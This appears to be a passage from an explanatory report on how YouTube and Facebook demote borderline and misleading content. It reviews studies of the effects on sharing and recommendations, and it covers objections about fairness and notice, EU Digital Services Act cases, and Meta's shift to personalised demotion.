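Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev studied recommendations across 816 political channels. According to the copy of WIRED's article at VideoNuze, they found that conspiracy channels lost most of their traffic to commercial right-wing channels, above all Fox News. This fits the rise of Fox News in the Berkeley data and means that demotion moved some of the audience to large broadcasters with a similar political outlook.

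### Did people share fewer of the videos elsewhere?

People can still post links to a demoted video on other sites. Buntain and colleagues examined whether they did so less often after the announcement. They collected about 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from October 2018 to May 2019, and counted the links to four groups of YouTube videos:

- 6,752 videos that the Berkeley classifier had flagged as conspiratorial;
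- about 86,000 videos from the 80 channels that appeared most often among those flagged, including many videos that the classifier had not flagged;
- about 41,000 videos from the Alternative Influence Network;
- about 790,000 videos from mainstream news channels, as a comparison.

Their method, an interrupted time series, looks for a break in a trend at a known date. For each group and each site, they fitted the equation

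ln(G + 1) = β₁ ln(V + 1) + β₂ ln(G′ + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

where G is the number of links to the group on a given day, G′ is the number on the day before, and V is the number of links to all YouTube videos that day. T is 0 before 25 January 2019 and 1 afterwards, so β₃ measures a sudden jump. The last variable, d, counts the days since the announcement, so β₄ measures a gradual change. The researchers expected a gradual change because YouTube had promised to phase in its new system.

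Sharing of the flagged conspiracy videos fell by an estimated 0.7 percent a day, averaged over Twitter and Reddit, and sharing of Alternative Influence Network videos fell by about 0.3 percent a day. After the announcement, the flagged videos' average share of all YouTube links was 21 percent lower on Twitter and 41 percent lower on Reddit than before it. Links to mainstream news increased on both sites, so the declines were not part of a general fall in sharing news from YouTube.

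The wider set of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels showed no such decline. Sharing of these videos rose by about 16 percent on Reddit after the announcement and did not change significantly on Twitter. Buntain and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The channels may have switched to milder videos and deleted or hidden their worst ones, and the researchers found that some flagged videos had disappeared. That would fit Zuckerberg's prediction that publishers would move away from the policy line. Or YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos in its recommendations with the next most similar ones, which often came from the same channels. In that case, demotion would have sent viewers to conspiracy channels' less obvious material.

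Buntain and colleagues are cautious about attributing any of these changes to YouTube. They measured sharing, not viewing, and they had to guess which videos YouTube had demoted. Twitter and Reddit may also have taken their own measures, and the public may have lost interest.

The equation also contains no term for a trend already under way before 25 January, so its estimate of the effect of YouTube's change could include a decline that began earlier. Such a decline is plausible. The flagged videos came from the Berkeley collection, so many of them were probably new during the boom of late 2018, and people tend to share a video less as it ages.

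The timing supports a link with demotion for the conspiracy videos, because sharing fell clearly in April 2019, when the Berkeley team saw recommendations fall. It is less convincing for the political channels, because their recommendations collapsed in February but sharing did not drop noticeably until mid-May. By then YouTube may have begun deleting videos under the stricter hate-speech policy it announced in June, though about 92 percent of the political videos were still on the site in July.

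### Later audits of YouTube

Most later research began after the change, so it has no earlier measurements for comparison. One team tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans from July to December 2020 and found little sign that recommendations led people into extremism, "possibly due to" YouTube's changes in 2019, according to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. The cause is uncertain because the same result could have appeared if recommendations had rarely had that effect before 2019.

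The people who watched such material were mostly a small group already inclined towards it. Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), a university account of the same research, attributes much of this viewing to subscriptions. YouTube's programme exempted subscribed channels, so it did little about the route these viewers used most.

People who did reach such videos could still find more. ADL (2021), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, published a national study in which 29 percent of the recommendations beside videos from extremist channels led to more of the same kind. The figure was 38 percent for "alternative" channels, which ADL regarded as possible gateways to extremism.

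Two other audits seem to contradict each other. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021) tested how YouTube, Reddit and Gab responded to an interest in far-right material, and concluded that only YouTube amplified extreme content. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) found that YouTube's recommendations had a moderating effect, if any.

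Hosseinmardi and colleagues used real people's viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One account then continued with what that person had watched next, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, and the difference was greatest for people who watched a lot of far-right content.

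The two audits used different comparisons. A system can recommend more extreme videos to people who have shown an interest in them and still recommend fewer than those people would choose on their own. Neither audit measured the effect of the 2019 change.

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) tested whether misinformation had decreased after YouTube's policy changes. Its researchers suspected that the differences they saw came mostly from changes in the available videos rather than from the recommender system. Such changes generally make it difficult to compare audits from different years. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, says in *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* that outside researchers lack the data for a proper audit and cannot use viewing histories donated by users to separate what people wanted from what YouTube suggested.

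### Facebook

Facebook does not appear to have published a figure for borderline posts comparable to YouTube's 70 percent. It said in 2018 that a story's future views fell by more than 80 percent on average once fact-checkers rated it false. That figure covers stories that a person had checked, which are much easier to identify than borderline posts.

Héloïse Théro and Emmanuel Vincent (2022) tested a related measure in *Investigating Facebook's Interventions Against Accounts That Repeatedly Share Misinformation*. They identified public pages and groups that had shared at least two false stories and tracked engagement with their posts during 2019 and 2020. After a page's second false story, engagement per post typically fell by about half. They found no similar drop after a group's second false story, although Facebook had announced a penalty for groups in April 2019. Instead, engagement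 per post in the groups suddenly halved around 9 June 2020.

These accounts had meanwhile been posting more, and the groups had doubled their output since early 2019, so total engagement with the pages and groups only returned to its early 2019 level. Demotion seems to have stopped it from growing further.

A software fault at Facebook later provided an accidental test of demotion. In March 2022 The Verge reported on an internal document about a surge of misinformation that engineers had noticed in October 2021. The feed had been distributing posts from repeat offenders instead of demoting them, and views rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The surge subsided after a few weeks but returned several times until engineers fixed the fault on 11 March.

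If views rose by 30 percent when demotion failed, working demotion had been preventing about 23 percent of the views that the posts would otherwise have received (30 out of every 130). This estimate is rough. The 30 percent was the peak of the surge, so the estimate is too high for the period as a whole, but the full effect of demotion was larger if some demotions were still working. Meta confirmed the fault. Its spokesman said that the company had detected inconsistent demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics, and that the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics.

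## What were the objections, and what became of the policies?

Demoting a post can work as the company intended and still be unfair to the person who wrote it. When YouTube announced its programme, Gizmodo asked what counted as borderline and who would decide.

### Is it wrong to be near the line?

Macdonald and Vaughan (2023), in *Moderating Borderline Content While Respecting Fundamental Values*, compare the policy line to a speed limit. If the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, a driver doing 49 or exactly 50 has done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, closeness to the line cannot by itself justify demoting a post. The platform has to name something else about the post that does.

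Macdonald and Vaughan find that platforms struggle to define borderline content. In 2022, YouTube's Neal Mohan described it as material that doesn't quite break the removal rules but that the company doesn't necessarily want to recommend. That describes YouTube's decision without giving a reason for it. Britain's Online Safety Bill originally covered a similar category, material that was "legal but harmful" to adults. The government dropped those provisions in 2022, partly because it could not define the category well enough.

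Zuckerberg's argument about incentives offers one answer to the speed-limit comparison. If engagement ranking gives borderline posts extra reach, the penalty only takes that extra reach away, so he did not need to show that the people posting them had done anything wrong. YouTube cannot use this answer, because it denies that borderline videos draw more engagement. It has to point to the harm a video might do, such as persuading a sick person to try a fake cure. On that reasoning, how close the video comes to breaking the rules hardly matters.

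The companies' best reply to the charge of vagueness is that they published their criteria. YouTube's evaluators worked from public guidelines, and Facebook later published the Content Distribution Guidelines, a list of what it demoted, which gave publishers much more detail than the word "borderline". *The need for greater transparency* (Rogers, 2025) gives examples of what Facebook counted as borderline, including near-nudity, sensationalised vaccine information, and language that dehumanises people who are not defined by a protected characteristic such as race or religion.

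Macdonald and Vaughan also recommend a list, but one that defines each type of content separately and has independent oversight of any additions. Facebook revised its own list every few months. Rogers adds that platforms give no measurable standard for how close to the line is too close, and YouTube's criteria include words like "insensitive", which two evaluators could easily interpret differently.

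More exact criteria would also be easier to evade. Macdonald and Vaughan accept that some vagueness can deter bad actors, but point out that people have still tried to define terrorism. Zuckerberg's sliding penalty should reduce evasion because it has no single threshold for a publisher to stay just below.

In *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, Gillespie (2022) raises a deeper objection to the idea of a line, arguing that companies treat complicated social behaviour as if it ran along one scale from acceptable to unacceptable. For example, a medical photograph and a suggestive one may show the same amount of skin, and a classifier that gives them the same score misses the important difference between them.

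### Demotion without notice

People can see when a platform has deleted a post, but as Gillespie points out, they cannot see when it has demoted one. The post's author sees only that fewer people responded, which could also mean that the post was dull or that bigger news broke that day. There is no normal level of reach to compare it with. Early viewers also affect how far a post travels later, so a small reduction at the start can grow. Some users ask friends to find and comment on their posts to check whether a platform is hiding them.

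Gillespie argues that demotion is content moderation, even though companies often assign it to the teams that run recommendations and describe it as improving quality. In 2022 he found that platforms published no data on what they demoted or by how much, and he wanted demotion to face the same scrutiny as deletion.

The argument for secrecy is that notifying users helps those who abuse the service, since a spammer who learns that a platform has hidden an account can open another. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) argues that European disclosure rules have effectively outlawed a tool that websites had long used against trolls. The risk of abuse is a good reason not to notify spammers, but a weak reason not to notify an author affected by a classifier's mistake, because an author who doesn't know about the mistake cannot ask anyone to correct it.

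The European Union's Digital Services Act mostly favours disclosure. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post must send the person who posted it a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises what the statement must include: the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and how to seek redress. The text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* lists demotion among the restrictions covered. The rule exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers much of the spam problem. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform.

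It is unclear how these rules apply to borderline content. According to *Article 17*, an unofficial online version of the provision, the duty applies when a platform restricts something because it is illegal or incompatible with the platform's terms. Most borderline posts are legal, and they comply with the rules on what users may post. If a company writes its demotion criteria into its terms, a demoted post is arguably incompatible with them, and its author should receive a statement. But a company that treats demotion as ordinary ranking can argue that it doesn't have to send one. Rogers expects platforms to keep concentrating on violations in their annual reports too, because the Act requires them to sort their figures by type of illegal content or type of violation.

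Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposes distinguishing demotion from ordinary ranking by defining demotion as an adjustment made to an engagement-based relevance score after it is calculated (Leerssen 2023). In the three-post example, the multiplier that cut post C from 10 to 2.80 would count as a demotion. If engineers instead changed the ranking objective so that C scored 2.80 from the start, its author would lose the same reach, but the definition would not apply. Leerssen accepts that the definition leaves out much of a platform's power over what people see.

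In July 2024, a Dutch court applied Article 17 to hidden restrictions. Danny Mekić, a legal academic with about 20,000 followers on X, had criticised a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. X's automated systems linked his posts to such material, and his account disappeared from search suggestions. X replied to his emails a month later with a general policy statement. Its lawyers confirmed the restriction only in January 2024, after X had lifted it.

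The Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken the Act and awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had claimed for his paid subscription. X had objected that explaining every such decision would be disproportionate, but the judge found no such general exception in the law. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on the subject. He also explains that few users could repeat Mekić's success, because anyone can show that an account is missing from search results, but it is very hard to prove that a feed has placed a post lower than it otherwise would have.

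Data protection law may offer users another way to learn about restrictions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026), the court told X in April 2026 to give a user extensive access to his personal data after a temporary automated restriction. Leerssen describes a Belgian case, also based on data protection law, in which a member of the European Parliament won more than €27,000 from Meta over undisclosed restrictions.

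Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public EU database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that demotion made up only 0.08 percent of the visibility restrictions it examined there. Facebook accounted for 98.2 percent of those demotions and Instagram for the rest. YouTube reported none, although it says its programme covers every market where it operates. It may have decided that borderline videos do not require a statement, or it may have filed some demotions under "other", which made up 8 percent of visibility restrictions.

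Enforcement against Meta has been slow. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation, partly into Meta's policy of demoting political content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU probes Meta’s political-content policies* (2024). In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that people appealing against Facebook's and Instagram's decisions could not explain their objections or supply evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promises to fix this legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. These changes will help people contest a demotion only if Meta tells them their content has been demoted. The inquiry into the visibility of political content continues.

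### Lawful speech and the right to be recommended

Conservatives worried that YouTube would use the programme to suppress unpopular opinions. In the Post Millennial article *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content*, Holtvluwer warned that voices outside the mainstream would slowly disappear unless YouTube set clear standards.

Sex workers have made similar complaints about several platforms, and Gillespie notes that they had to gather the evidence themselves. Rules on suggestive content can affect them more than most users. A pole dancer may lose reach on nearly everything she publishes, rather than just on an occasional revealing photograph.

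YouTube replied that people could still find and watch the videos. The writer Renée DiResta argued more generally in 2018 that "free speech does not mean free reach" and that nobody has a right to algorithmic amplification. A recommender system has to leave out almost everything on the site, so no individual creator can reasonably claim a place in its recommendations.

Macdonald and Vaughan think people have stretched DiResta's slogan too far. She was responding to politicians' complaints about censorship, which she thought distracted from the faults of amplification. Others now use it to claim that demotion does not restrict speech at all. Macdonald and Vaughan cite the US Supreme Court's view that burdening speech differs from banning it only in degree. They would ask what legitimate purpose a demotion serves, whether a milder measure would work, and whether the author can appeal.

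The burden is greater for creators who rely more on recommendations. An established channel can reach its subscribers without them, but a new channel with no subscribers may have almost no viewers, even if its videos stay available on YouTube. The Amsterdam court took a similar view of search on X. Mekić's followers were a tiny fraction of the service's roughly 64 million users, which suggested that being findable by everyone else was an important part of what X offered.

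DiResta's argument also does not rebut a complaint about unequal treatment. Even if nobody is owed a recommendation, a platform acts unfairly if it demotes one group's posts and recommends equivalent posts by another. Outsiders cannot check how often this happens, because they do not know which posts the companies demoted.

### Did Facebook hold back?

Other critics thought the companies demoted too little. A company that profits from engagement decides how heavily to demote borderline posts. Gillespie suspects that demotion makes engagement ranking seem more normal, because people argue about the exceptions instead of asking whether posts should circulate some other way.

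Facebook's "hate bait" classifier identified posts that did not strictly break the hate speech rules but provoked many hateful comments. Facebook used it to demote posts in groups but not on pages, which publishers use. Two people with knowledge of the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had insisted on this limit after finding that a broader demotion would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

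Guy Rosen, who led the company's integrity work, denied that the project was shelved because of political concerns or lost usage. He said that using the classifier on pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments. A page's opponents could also reduce its reach by filling it with toxic comments.

Rosen described a real weakness in any classifier that judges a post by its replies. It could also affect groups, though sabotage may be harder there because administrators can choose whom to admit. His explanation and much of what the two sources said could both be true, since a policy team can have political worries about a classifier that is flawed in other ways. Tests showing how often the classifier wrongly flagged posts on pages would help settle the question, but Facebook has not released any.

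A few days after the 2020 US presidential election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal quality scores for news publishers. CNN and NPR became more visible, while highly partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less so. Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Rosen said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

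The episode supports the charge that Facebook could have done more, because the company changed the feed within days once it wanted to. It also shows why other critics feared demotion, since a handful of executives had used a secret score to raise and lower the audiences of major news publishers. Unless someone outside the company could check how Facebook used demotion, strengthening it would have satisfied the first group of critics but alarmed the second.

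### Meta's move to personalised demotion

Meta was still adding demotions in late 2021 and early 2022, but over the next three years it removed far more than it added. The table combines changelog entries from Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) with the company's January 2025 announcement, as described in The New York Times' *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

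| Date | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Added hostile speech to its guideline on borderline content |
| December 2022 | Added personalised demotions to its account of how ranking works |
| March 2023 | Stopped using broad public distrust of a news publisher as a ranking signal |
| June 2023 | Stopped demoting borderline vaccine content |
| October 2023 | Removed the borderline guideline, citing personalised ranking |
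| January 2025 | Announced the end of a fact-checking programme |
| July 2025 | Removed fourteen more guidelines |

Meta continued to demote borderline posts after the October 2023 change. It says it still reduces the distribution of sexually suggestive photographs, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images, but "for those who prefer not to see it". The remaining guidelines describe reductions that apply to everyone.

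The difference is easy to see in the toy example. Suppose the score for each user is

score = predicted engagement × (1 − s × p)

where p is again the probability that the post is borderline and s is the strength of the penalty. A uniform policy sets s at 0.8 for everyone, so post C, with a predicted engagement of 10 and a p of 0.9, falls to 2.80 in every feed. A personalised policy might set s at 0.8 for a user who dislikes such posts and at 0 for one who doesn't mind them. C then scores 2.80 for the first user and keeps its 10 for the second, where it ranks first.

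Personalising the penalty gives up much of the deterrent that Zuckerberg wanted in 2018, because a publisher whose audience enjoys borderline posts has little reason to stop writing them. The change is easier to defend as a service to viewers, and it addresses part of the complaint about lawful speech, since creators can still reach people who want their work. It does less to protect people harmed by what others read, such as the targets of borderline hate speech.

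Much also depends on how Meta learns what each person prefers. If it relies on clicks and comments, it may conclude that people want the posts that Zuckerberg said they engaged with but disliked. Survey answers or an explicit setting would avoid this mistake more often.

Zuckerberg had promised users such a setting in 2018. In July 2021, Instagram introduced a similar control for its Explore page, with the options "allow", "limit" and "limit even more". "Limit" was the default, so, as Gillespie points out, the control also revealed that Instagram was already reducing such content.

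In March 2026, a Dutch appeals court upheld a ruling that Meta must let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram see posts in chronological order, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). Users who choose that order avoid both the penalties on borderline posts and the engagement ranking that the penalties were meant to correct.

Meta had begun to retreat from these policies before its January 2025 announcement, having removed the borderline guideline fifteen months earlier. The announcement mattered more for misinformation than for borderline content, because ending a fact-checking programme removed a source of the ratings that Facebook used to demote false stories.

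The guidelines Meta removed that July included those on sensationalist health content, repeat offenders and Click-Gap, the signal it had introduced in 2019. Meta gave a reason for only one of the fourteen removals: it said it now used personalised ranking for comments that people were likely to report or hide. In earlier entries, it had often said that it no longer reduced the content in question. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether Meta ended the other thirteen demotions or only stopped listing them. In its general description of demotion, updated the same day, Meta still says that a poster's past violations can affect distribution. The published list had been Facebook's best answer to the charge of vagueness, but it is now much less informative.

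### YouTube's position

YouTube has officially kept its programme, which it had extended to every market by March 2021. On a policy page still online in June 2025, YouTube says it aims to keep views of borderline content from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5 percent. It does not say what total this is a percentage of, and it gives no current figure. If the target refers to all views on the site, YouTube may have needed little further reduction to meet it, because borderline content already made up less than 1 percent of viewing.

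YouTube has meanwhile become more lenient about what it removes. In December 2024 it told moderators that a video in the public interest, such as a city council meeting or campaign rally, could stay up if as much as half of it broke the rules, up from a quarter. The New York Times learned of the change from training material and reported that YouTube, unlike Meta and X, had made no public statement about relaxing its moderation. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) reports that a year later YouTube set out such exceptions in several of its public guidelines, including those on hate speech and misinformation.

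These changes concern removal, and YouTube has not said whether it recommends the videos it now leaves up. If its classifier labels them borderline, YouTube will demote more videos under the looser rules. If YouTube also exempts them from demotion, they could reach many people who never searched for them.

YouTube still uses recommendations to discourage other kinds of content. In October 2026, it said it would stop recommending unoriginal clips in Shorts, its short-video service (Romero, 2026, *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*).
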